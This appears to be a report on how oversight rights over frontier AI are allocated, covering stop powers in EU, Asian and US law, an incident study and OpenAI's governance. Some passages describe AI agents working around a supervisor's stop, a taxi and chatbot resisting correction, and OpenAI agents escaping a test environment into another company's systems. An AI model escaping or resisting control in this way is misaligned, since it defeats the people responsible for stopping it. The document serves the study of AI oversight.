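# Formal and informal allocation of oversight rights over powerful AI systems

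## What oversight rights are, and what makes them formal or informal

An oversight right over an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a recognised entitlement to inspect, correct, stop or restart the system, or to order someone else to do so. Governments, company boards, customers and individual engineers can all hold such rights. Most debate about these rights concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a few private companies build and run. Some people want the law to specify who may do what to these systems. Others prefer informal influence through requests, threats, publicity, money and custom, which can change what a developer does even though nobody has a binding right to demand it. Under either approach, someone has to know who may shut down a powerful system that misbehaves, and who may order the shutdown.

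*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that every AI developer should state publicly who inside the organisation can stop the training or use of a frontier system. Someone who can only recommend a stop, request a delay or publish concerns does not count. In the paper's view, outsiders at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. The US government did bring about the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026, but it had to use export-control law to do so.

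### Four rights, and the ability to use them

A right to inspect lets its holder examine or test a system. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release, according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. The institute could run tests and offer feedback but could not insist on changes. A right to correct lets its holder require changes. South Korea's science minister may order a company to end or correct a breach of its safety duties after an investigation. A right to stop lets its holder halt a system. Vietnam's AI law lets state agencies require the temporary suspension of a system after a serious incident. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, describes the South Korean and Vietnamese powers.

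Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, propose separating the right to restart an AI system from the right to restrict it, because restarting needs more evidence than stopping. Weak but alarming evidence can justify a narrow emergency halt, but showing that the system is safe to run again takes much more. Under their proposal, pre-authorised restrictions take effect immediately and are reviewed afterwards, while a restart requires new evidence and independent approval. If a company must stop on a regulator's order but may resume on its own judgment, the regulator can only delay the company. If nobody clearly holds the right to restart, a cautious official may reasonably fear that a brief halt will become permanent and hesitate to order it.

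None of these rights guarantees the technical ability to exercise it. Han and Boyle imagine a group of AI agents that runs deliveries. At first every trip needs a fresh route, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding routes. Later some agents learn to keep old routes and others learn to repair broken communication links. The supervisor still has the right to close the region and can still withhold routes, but the vehicles keep arriving. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system's technical access may also exceed its authorisation. Similarly, an engineer may hold the passwords to a model but have no authority to take it offline.

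Perez tried to measure whether legal or institutional authority or technology is more often missing when an AI system causes harm and nobody stops it. He had two language models code 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and in 972 of them nobody stopped the system. In 632 of those 972, a stop was possible in principle but something necessary was missing, which was authority in 506 cases and technology in 126. For AI agents acting with little supervision, however, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. The overall split depends a good deal on Perez's decision to count deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps, and 35 agent cases is a small number. Still, anyone who allocates rights over more autonomous systems would be unwise to assume that the means of stopping them already exist.

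### Why a stop button gives nobody the right to order a stop

Legislators have often required developers to build in a way to stop their systems. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply them with a "stop" button or something similar that lets a human overseer interrupt them. This duty concerns what the provider builds, so a provider who supplies a working button has complied. If the system then gets out of control and the overseer doesn't press the button, a regulator cannot use this provision to have it pressed because, as Perez observes, no public authority may invoke it.

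Any rule of this form would leave the same gap, because enforcing a duty to maintain a stop button can secure the button but not a halt. Perez recalls that in 1893 the US Congress required railways to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control the train's speed. A rule like that equips the driver, but giving anyone else the right to order the train to halt takes a further rule. Perez therefore separates three things that people tend to confuse under the name "kill switch": a public authority's power to order a halt, a private party's duty to carry one out, and a requirement to build in the capacity. This report uses "stop power" to mean the power to order a halt. That power also depends on the requirement to build in the capacity, since ordering a halt achieves very little if nobody can stop the system.

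### From statute to custom

An oversight right is formal when a binding rule assigns it to a named holder. Statute is the clearest source of such rights. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, for example, the European Commission may require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission may fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

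Contracts can also create oversight rights, on a smaller scale. Under California's AI Transparency Act, a company that licenses its generative AI system to others must revoke a licence within 96 hours if the licensee alters the system so that it can no longer label its output's origin. The licensee must then stop using the system, but everyone else can continue. The statute compels the provider to act, but the provider stops the use by revoking the licence. Company charters also assign decision rights. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives the example of the ordinary corporation, where directors have wide powers and shareholders decide only particular matters such as mergers, charter changes and the election of directors. In an AI company with such a charter, the directors could halt a model, while the shareholders could at most replace the directors.

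Voluntary agreements look similar on paper but bind less. In September 2026 the US president and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommends internal controls and outside audits. The president called it "morally binding". Perez found nothing in it about halting a system. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that voluntary governance of this sort sets minimum standards that bind only those who sign.

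Governments and employees can also put pressure on AI companies without any agreed text. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, and the companies appeared to carry on, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). Threats can be more effective. In November 2023 most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed, and he returned within days. Publicity works more slowly. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public statement calling for an international capacity to pace automated AI development.

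Custom is the hardest to recognise from outside. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the poll before a rocket launch, in which every station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the launch. The right to hold the launch is formal if the team has written the poll into its procedures, and customary if the team only expects everyone to respect a "no-go", though the custom may work just as well.

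Helmke and Levitsky (2003) distinguish formal from informal institutions in *Informal Institutions and Comparative Politics*. Formal institutions are rules that people codify openly and communicate through channels widely accepted as official. Informal institutions are shared rules, usually unwritten, that people create and enforce outside those channels. Formal rules need not involve the state, so a private company's charter counts as formal. Whether a rule is formal also doesn't depend on whether it works, so a statute that everyone ignores is still formal. Informal rules differ from habits because people enforce them. A man who keeps his hat on in church can expect disapproval, whereas most people take off their coats in a restaurant because they are warm. Similarly, a developer that shows its models to officials only because it finds this convenient is not following a rule.

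The test of formality needs to be a little stricter for oversight rights. A published accord counts here as informal influence, because the developer can decline when someone relies on it to stop a model. Helmke and Levitsky might well count it as formal, since it is openly codified.

### Who decides in fact

Even a binding right may leave its holder with little control. The economists Aghion and Tirole call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". A superior can have formal authority without real authority when her subordinate knows more than she does. She can always overrule him, but if she cannot tell a good proposal from a bad one, and his aims are not too far from her own, she does best to approve what he suggests.

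A small example, adapted from their model, shows how this happens. Suppose a supervisor has the formal right to choose how a laboratory responds to a fault in a running model. The engineers know of three responses, which look alike to her:

- A thorough repair is worth 10 to her.
- A quick patch is worth 4.
- The third response would cut off a hospital that depends on the model, and is worth −30.

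Rejecting all of them is worth 0. If she picks one at random, she can expect (10 + 4 − 30) ÷ 3, or about −5.3. Suppose she knows that the engineers would never propose the third response, and that they favour the thorough repair in 40% of cases and the quick patch, which is less work, in the rest. Approving whatever they propose is then worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4, so she approves.

Suppose next that she has time to investigate one case in five. In those cases she learns which response is which and insists on the thorough repair. In the other four she signs. The result is a quick patch in 48% of all cases (0.8 × 0.6), although she could have refused every one of them. In Aghion and Tirole's notation her expected benefit, before the cost of her own effort, is

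E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

where B is the value of her preferred option, E the chance that she is informed, e the chance that the engineers are, and α the share of B that she can expect when they get their way. With B = 10, E = 0.2, e = 1 and α = 0.64, this comes to 7.12. She is better off than if she refused everything, which is exactly why she keeps signing.

The result depends on how much she trusts the engineers and on what happens if she refuses. If she believed they would propose the harmful response in more than about 18% of cases, refusing everything would be better than signing blindly. But if refusing is itself dangerous because it leaves a faulty model running, she will accept worse proposals.

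Aghion and Tirole identify conditions that shift real authority to subordinates while the superior keeps the formal right. A superior with too many subordinates has less time for each. When a decision is urgent, she is more likely to approve it after a cursory look. She may also hold back deliberately to build a reputation for stepping in only on important matters. Real authority is therefore hard to measure. The supervisor in the example overrules the engineers in 12% of cases, but an outsider who saw only that figure could not tell whether she was overworked, was holding back deliberately, or agreed with the engineers' other decisions.

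In the model, more checking can reduce what the supervisor learns from her engineers. The likelier she is to know the answer herself, the less they gain from looking for good responses, so they look less hard. When their aims differ sharply from hers, they also have reason to withhold information she might use to overrule them. Aghion and Tirole limit this point to open-ended work. Where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrongdoing, as with embezzlement or tax fraud, closer checking improves behaviour. An inspector looking for a practice that the rules already forbid can therefore check more closely than one who depends on engineers to discover what went wrong.

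The better-informed subordinate may also be an AI system. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to managers who use AI when making decisions, and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while the managers keep formal sign-off.

### How informal rules affect formal ones

Informal rules can make a formal right work or leave it with no practical effect. Helmke and Levitsky classify informal rules by whether the formal rules are effective, and whether the people who follow the informal rule want results compatible with those the formal rules would produce.

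| | Formal rules are effective | Formal rules are ineffective |
|---|---|---|
| **Compatible aims** | Complementary | Substitutive |
| **Conflicting aims** | Accommodating | Competing |

A complementary informal rule fills a gap in a formal one. For example, a laboratory's written policy that entitles the engineer on duty to halt a training run will do more good if colleagues never punish the engineer for a halt that turns out to have been unnecessary. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Toyota, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the line and nobody may punish them for it.

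People turn to an accommodating rule when they dislike what a formal rule produces but cannot change it or openly break it, so they follow its wording while defeating its purpose. For example, a release committee may have to approve every new model before it ships, but its members have come to understand that they approve everything by Friday, so they sign without reviewing the models.

When a formal rule and an informal rule compete, a person has to break one to follow the other. Helmke and Levitsky cite a study of civil servants in Ghana, most of whom expected to lose standing in their communities if they put bureaucratic rules above obligations to their kin. A safety officer would be in a similar position if the company handbook required her to stop a dangerous release, but management never enforced the handbook and her colleagues treated any delay as disloyalty.

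Substitutive rules do what formal institutions have failed to do, and American oversight of frontier models in 2026 is a fair example. Congress had passed no law for stopping AI systems, and in a June executive order the president declined to authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. In August the leading companies agreed to a voluntary framework that lets the government review their frontier models (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). The government kept the text private, and the following month ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish it. Strictly, the formal rule here was absent rather than ineffective, but Helmke and Levitsky include a similar case, in which Peruvian villagers set up their own patrols after the army and other state agencies abandoned their territory.

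These differences affect how well law can replace custom. Helmke and Levitsky expect people to have less use for an informal substitute once the formal institution becomes effective, so a good statute might replace the voluntary framework. A new statute would do much less about the committee that approves everything by Friday, because its members already comply with the existing rule.

A person who must allocate oversight rights, or judge an existing allocation, therefore has to start by finding out who may already give a binding order under current law. The next steps are to examine whether rights inside AI companies survive a real dispute, and then to review what happened in 2026, when officials tried orders, requests and threats on the same few developers. Only with these facts can the person weigh the case for fixing the rights in law against the case for informal influence. Whoever receives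 a right must also be fit to use it. This requirement raises Jason Brennan's competence principle, which holds that people have a right not to be subjected to high-stakes political decisions made incompetently or in bad faith. The last steps are to choose the overseers and then draft their powers.

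## Who may stop an AI system under the law in force

South Korean law has provided for the emergency shutdown of AI since 2020. Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the science minister publish a list of minimum safety measures, including emergency shutdown, and recommend that developers and providers adopt them. The article also lets the head of any central government agency request a shutdown when necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to.

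A reader can find the oversight rights in a text like this by asking who holds each right, what it covers and whether anyone has to obey. The minister's recommendation binds nobody, so it is informal influence. An agency head's "request" is a formal stop power, despite its mild name, because the recipient must comply. Its weakness is that every agency head holds it and none has the lead, and Perez finds it hard to see how this could work in an actual emergency. Because the minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown mechanism, an agency head might also order a halt that a company has no means of carrying out. The company might even cite this as its good cause for not complying.

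A stop power also depends on its trigger, the evidence or event that a rule requires before anyone may use the power. In Article 60 the trigger is imminent harm to life or body, and the agency can judge for itself whether such harm is coming. Other laws leave that judgment to the company.

### Forty instruments, seven with a binding stop

Perez asked similar questions about forty AI governance instruments. He included laws, international texts, technical standards and company frameworks whose main purpose is to govern AI systems or services. He left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that only forbid a particular output. He counted provisions that gave someone the power to order the interruption of a system or service, or that required someone to carry out an interruption or make one possible. He did not count measures against a single user,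 because the service keeps running for everyone else.

Seven of the forty passed.

| Instrument | Who may order a halt, or must carry one out | What stops | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Deployers, providers, national authorities, the European Commission | A deployer's use, or the supply of a system or model | Risk, or a breach of the Act |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Head of any central agency | The running system | Imminent harm to life or body |
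| Korea, Framework Act on AI | Science minister | The company's supply of the system | A breach that an investigation has confirmed |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developers, providers, state agencies | The running system, or its supply | A serious incident |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Providers, regulators | Illegal content, or the service | Illegal content; refusal to correct a violation, or serious circumstances |
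| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Providers, regulators | The service | A major security threat; refusal to correct a violation, or serious circumstances |
| California, AI Transparency Act | The provider | One licensee's use | The licensee removes the labelling function |

By Perez's count, only three of the seven laws provide a way to stop an AI system in operation: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's law and the older Korean act. The other four provide only for ending a service or someone's use of it.

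The count of seven out of forty makes binding law look scarcer than it is. Thirteen of the forty are American state statutes on companion chatbots, which address the same problem in much the same way. Another nine are technical standards or corporate commitments, where nobody would expect to find a public stop power. Counting the chatbot statutes once and setting aside everything except national and regional instruments gives seven out of sixteen. California's place among the seven is debatable, since a revoked licence stops only one licensee and Perez left out measures against single users. Unlike a single user, a licensee may run a whole service, but a stricter count would exclude California and leave no American instrument on the list.

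The omissions he found within the seven are harder to dispute. None of the seven specifies who may restart a halted system or on what evidence, so none assigns the restart right that Han and Boyle want to keep separate. They also don't name the servers on which a deployed system runs, the chips in those servers or the power supply.

### The European Union after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act has the most stop provisions of any text in the survey, but some of the main ones do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that postponed most duties concerning high-risk systems. These are systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit and policing, and AI in certain regulated products. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices and lifts.

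The Act is one of three instruments that cover a running system, and because of the delay its most direct provisions will not apply for at least another year. These are the stop button in Article 14(4)(e) and the duties in Articles 26(5) and 20. Article 26(5) will require a deployer (an organisation that uses the system) to suspend its use if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when people follow the provider's instructions. Article 20 will require a provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaches the Act.

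Some systems may escape these duties for longer. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private company could therefore launch a recruitment system in November 2027, leave its design largely unchanged, and never have to provide a stop button under the Act. AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps with little supervision, may escape the duties for a different reason. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones, and that the Act's oversight rules are poorly suited to systems meant to run largely autonomously.

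Even when Article 26(5) applies, the deployer will have to decide for itself whether the trigger has occurred, though it will usually know much less about the system than the provider, who also writes the instructions. The duty can also move away from the company best able to act. Under Article 25, a firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it becomes the system's provider, and the original developer is no longer the provider, even if it still operates the system. The Omnibus lists the documents and technical access that the original developer then owes the new provider to help it comply with the Act, but nothing in the list concerns stopping the system.

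Public authorities do have powers that apply now. Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which police the safety of products on sale:

- Under Article 79, if an authority finds that a system presents a risk and breaches the Act, it must require the operator to fix, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the operator fails to act, the authority must restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall the system itself.
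- Article 81 extends a justified national measure of this kind to every member state.
- Article 82 deals with a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is dangerous anyway. The authority must require the operator to remove the risk.
- Article 83 allows restriction or recall for persistent formal failures, such as missing technical documentation.

Perez classes all of these as powers over market availability. However, he points out that the Act defines "recall" to include taking a system out of service or disabling its use. A recall order could therefore stop a system that customers already run, which makes the European position somewhat stronger than his classification suggests.

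Articles 82 and 83 probably have little practical use before December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are part of the postponed chapter. Article 79 can already support action against breaches of duties that are in force, including transparency duties and the Act's prohibitions. Since 2 December 2026, those prohibitions have covered systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

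The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is now the most important authority for companies that build frontier models. The Omnibus made it the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's own chatbot. If another company builds a chatbot on that model, a national authority usually supervises it. The Office may enter business premises, copy records and order a company to provide access to an AI system and explain it. It may also withdraw or recall a system. To enforce its orders, it can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) compares these powers to those of European competition regulators.

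The comparison also suggests that the Office may move slowly. It must send a company its preliminary findings before deciding that the company has broken the rules, and it has up to four months to tell a national authority whether it will take up a case. The Court of Justice can review its decisions. These protections are sensible in a long investigation, but they would not help much if an agent were doing damage that had to be stopped within hours.

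The Commission's separate power over models, under Article 93(1)(c), is the only binding provision in Perez's survey that applies to a general-purpose model rather than the systems built on it. The Act describes it as a power to request measures, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses. The commitments in a voluntary code of practice are nominally stronger. Signatories promise to withhold or withdraw a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable, but they decide for themselves which risks are acceptable.

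Many parties in the EU can require or carry out some kind of halt, and the EU AI Act connects them mainly through duties to notify one another. A deployer that suspends its use of a system must inform the provider or distributor and the authority. A provider that takes corrective action must inform its distributors and customers. Providers have up to 15 days to report most serious incidents, or 10 if someone has died. None of these duties requires anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

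### Vietnam, China and Korea's newer law

Vietnam assigns responsibility for stopping an AI system more clearly than any other country in the survey. Under Article 12 of its Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident. State agencies can order a suspension, recall or reassessment without waiting for the company to fail to act.

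Under a transitional rule in Article 35, systems already running when the law took effect have a year to comply, or eighteen months in health care, education and finance. During that time the state authority may have a system suspended or shut down if it determines that the system poses a risk of serious harm. Oddly, this means officials can stop an old system because it is dangerous, whereas under Article 12 they can stop a new one only after a serious incident.

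China's rules grew out of information control and mostly provide for stopping services. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it. Regulators can warn the provider or order it to correct a violation, and if it refuses, or if the circumstances are serious, they can order it to suspend the service. The 2026 measures on human-like AI, which cover services such as companion chatbots, add a duty closer to safety. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop providing it, and must keep the relevant records. Perez found no other instrument in force that addresses what to preserve when a service stops. Several regulators share the power to order a halt under both sets of measures, but neither set contains a provision directed at the underlying model as it runs.

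Korea's newer law, the Framework Act on AI, has applied since January 2026. It requires operators to manage risks and to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and providers of high-impact AI to assign people to oversee it. These duties seem to presuppose some way to stop a system, but the Act does not expressly require one. If the science minister orders a company to end a breach, the company may have to stop supplying the system until it has the required safeguards. Such an order has to wait for an investigation, so Korea still relies on Article 60 of the older act in an emergency.

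### The United States

No American law written specifically for AI gives an official the power to halt a running system. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 comes closest to a national policy on frontier models. It directs officials to work with developers on a voluntary framework, under which a developer could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

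Under Section 3(c) of the order, nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing new models. Preclearance would require a developer to get official approval before going ahead. The clause limits only what officials may read into Section 3 and does not affect their powers under other laws, including the export controls behind the withdrawal of two Anthropic models a week later. The order does not establish who may stop a model that is already in use. It divides AI security tasks among five senior officials without naming a lead, and according to Perez none of the five was involved in the withdrawal. For harm that has already happened, the order directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

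California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose current version takes effect on 1 January 2027, require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to an office in the Department of Financial Services in New York. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Neither law gives the recipient any power to interrupt the model or any instructions for handling the report, so a state official who learned that a model had escaped its developer's control could still have to ask the developer to stop it.

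The state laws on companion chatbots have a similar gap. They require operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to refer those who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but not to end the conversation.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not give anyone the power to stop an AI system either. Its signatories say that "it may make sense" to turn its recommended controls and audits into law over time, but Congress has not yet done so. Congress has also not passed the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026 that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

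### Stop powers in older law

Many of the officials who can stop an AI system today get that power from laws other than AI statutes. Perez excluded vehicle codes from his survey, for example, but the Texas code requires a state department to suspend, revoke or restrict an automated vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle is unsafe to operate.

The US Food and Drug Administration can recall a medical device or withdraw its authorisation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares six arrangements for governing AI, rates the agency's accountability regime as strong, partly because of these powers. By early 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI. None used generative AI, and most were narrow systems whose performance its reviewers could still assess, so the agency's record is only modest evidence of how a similar regulator would cope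 with a frontier model.

The US Federal Trade Commission has also obtained orders against particular uses of AI. In 2024 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete the facial recognition models it had developed from customers' images, and it may not use such technology in its shops for five years. Such an order is hard to verify because a company can copy a model quickly and an outsider cannot easily tell whether every copy has been deleted. The Commission relies on the company's sworn statement.

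These powers depend on what the system is doing. An agency that can take a car off the road or recall a scanner has no general authority over the model inside it, and a frontier model may do many other things that no such agency regulates.

### What happened in 1,213 incidents

Perez's study of incidents gives some idea of how often anyone uses the existing powers to stop AI systems. He drew on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms, as it stood in May 2026. He used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his coding rules and had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex code the other 1,400 separately. The models coded whether AI was central to the harm and what, if anything, had stopped the system. They also coded whether stopping it had been feasible and what means, if any, were missing. Where they disagreed, Perez decided the case himself or applied rules he had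 fixed beforehand. After he removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, 1,213 remained.

Nobody stopped the system in 972 of these cases, or about 80%. In the other 241, companies decided to stop the system in 76 cases, agencies or other executive bodies ordered a stop in 58, and courts ordered one in 41. Platforms and cloud providers cut off 34 systems, and automatic cut-offs inside the system stopped 32. The official orders often rested on older law. For instance, California's motor vehicle department suspended the company Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021, and aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

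The 80% figure partly reflects what Perez counted as a stop. In 2016 a security robot in a California shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but this was not a stop under Perez's definition because the harm was already over. The database also records things that went wrong, so it is unlikely to include a halt that prevented any harm. The figure therefore shows how seldom anyone interrupted a reported harm while it was happening, but it can't be used to estimate how often people stop AI systems in general.

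In 340 of the 972 cases, someone could have stopped the system but nobody did, so new legal powers might not have helped. In the other 632, the balance between missing authority and missing technology varied greatly. The table divides these cases first by type of harm and then by how independently the system acted.

| | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
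| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems assisting a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Perez's main example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Researchers documented its errors and racial disparities, but neither the courts that heard challenges to it nor anyone else halted it. Rost is less pessimistic about such tools, observing that several jurisdictions have restricted or withdrawn them through ordinary channels. He thinks the main obstacle is that no single authority has jurisdiction over every deployment. On his account, many officials can each stop the tool locally, so it may be misleading to call authority simply absent.

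Perez counts deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps because, he argues, victims mainly lack someone with a duty to remove the material. But reliably screening such content before it spreads is not technically feasible either. Perez estimates that reversing his rule in the 78 cases where he used it to settle a disagreement between coders would lower the legal share from 80% to 77% or 68%, depending on how those cases were reclassified. This test understates the rule's effect, because the coders also applied it where they agreed. Both cited it in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all 249 counted as technical instead, the legal share would be 257 out of 632, or about 41%. The contrast between types of system is therefore safer to rely on than the overall total.

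The two models coding the incidents agreed in 80% of them on what had stopped a system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez re-examined 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five. The overall rate at which systems were not stopped is more reliable. It was 82.6% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically.

The evidence on agents is thin in a different way, since only six of the 30 agentic cases in which technology was missing involved software agents, while 15 involved vehicles and eight involved robots. Across all cases, Perez found just two systems that resisted being stopped: a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the chatbot Grok, which in 2025 kept returning to a political topic despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. His data end before July 2026, when OpenAI's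 agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems.

If software agents resemble the cars and robots in this respect, giving an official the authority to stop them will achieve little unless someone also has to build a way to stop them. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the only binding provision in the survey that expressly requires a provider to do so. It does not apply before December 2027, and will then cover only agents that count as high-risk.

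## Whether rights inside AI companies hold in practice

Few officials can order a company to stop running a frontier model, so the decision usually falls to the company. Its charter or safety policy may well give someone the right to stop the model, but an outsider can't tell from the document alone whether that person could do so while colleagues, investors and customers wanted it to keep running.

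### A test for rights that exist on paper

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test. A company that tells the public who can stop its systems should supply four things:

- The name of the person who owns the decision. A committee or a job title does not count.
- The date on which the arrangement took effect, or will take effect.
- A number that somebody else could measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge.
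- A stop that someone has used, or has tested while independent observers watched. If neither has happened, the company should admit it.

If any of the four is missing, they would publish the reply as a non-answer. Suppose a fictional laboratory announces that its safety committee may pause any deployment. That reply has none of the four. Suppose instead it says that Anna Berg, also fictional, has been able to halt any deployment since 1 March, and that she has challenged nine of forty planned releases and changed four. She has never halted a model outside a drill, but she took one offline within twelve minutes in a drill that an outside evaluator watched. This reply passes, even though Berg has never used her main power, because an outsider can check each part of it.

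Rosenbacke and colleagues care more about how many decisions changed after a challenge than about the number of stops. Frequent stops can mean that the overseer is vigilant, or that earlier checks let too much through. Any published figure can also change how people behave, as when a surgeon keeps the death rate among his patients down by refusing the sickest ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge a decision by the evidence and reasons behind it rather than by how it turned out.

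A drill can show that the switch works, but not whether Berg would use it when a halt might make her employer lose its lead over competitors. An outsider therefore also needs to know who can dismiss her and who pays her. Even an independent official may hold back. Switzerland's financial regulator had concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

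The ideas behind the test are old. Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty earlier mechanisms and label each by the question it illustrates.

| Question | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Who inside the organisation can refuse, and who answers for saying yes? | 14 | The Roman tribunes' veto; two keys for a nuclear weapon |
| Who outside checks the decision? | 13 | The vehicle inspection; the outside auditor |
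| Can checking keep pace with building? | 10 | Quarantine; the automatic halt on a stock exchange |
| All three | 8 | The football referee; the train driver's dead man's handle |
| Why must the answers be public? | 5 | Published company accounts; the register of politicians' interests |

They conclude that almost every mechanism began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. They want one laboratory to start the same way, by publishing its answers. Their list gives only the idea behind each mechanism and a reference, so readers cannot use it to check the conclusion, and some entries fit badly. The United States and the Soviet Union had to agree in 1987 before either could inspect the other's missile sites, and a committee of regulators set the bank capital ratio as an international standard.

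They also chose the fifty examples to illustrate their principles, and they say the examples are not evidence that such arrangements would transfer to AI. Some of the examples are failures, including Enron, which paid its auditor millions. The auditor approved its accounts, and both firms collapsed. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. The test is still worth using because an outsider can apply it without accepting the history behind it.

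### OpenAI's board in 2023 and its safety committee since 2025

OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive and had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. In November 2023, in the best-known use of a formal right inside an AI company, they dismissed Sam Altman, announcing that he had lost their confidence. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes how OpenAI's main investor, Microsoft, then pressed for his return, along with venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff. Five days after the dismissal, Altman was chief executive again, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned.

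OpenAI's board would have done fairly well on the test. Its members' names were public, its power was in force, and it had just used that power to dismiss the chief executive. No court overturned the dismissal. The directors gave way because the staff, who held valuable equity in a business worth about $80 billion, threatened to leave, and the directors could not run the company without them. Rosenbacke and colleagues think that a person in control should have something to lose by failing to act, but OpenAI's directors faced this threat because they had acted.

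Anyone judging an internal right should therefore also ask what opponents of an order could withhold and whether the order would still stand a week later. The answers probably depend on the order. Dismissing a popular chief executive put everyone's job and savings at risk at once, and when the directors explained the decision, they cited no particular danger that staff could weigh against that risk. Delaying one model by a month would have threatened much less, and staff and investors might have accepted it. A single dispute about a person is weak evidence of how they would respond to an order about a model.

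In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Under terms OpenAI settled with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board can require safeguards and can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds. On safety questions, the directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

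This improves on the 2023 arrangement, because the committee can hold back a model without dismissing anybody. It may not hold in a dispute, though, because the foundation's board and the company's board overlapped heavily when the new structure began, so much the same people would be on both sides. The decision also belongs to a committee, whereas Rosenbacke and colleagues want a person to make it. An outsider would also want to know how many releases the committee has changed and whether it has ever halted one.

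The committee's clearest power is over releases, but the OpenAI agents that reached another company's systems in July 2026 were still in internal training and evaluations. The committee might have used its general power to require safeguards against them if someone had first recognised the problem. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May and did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

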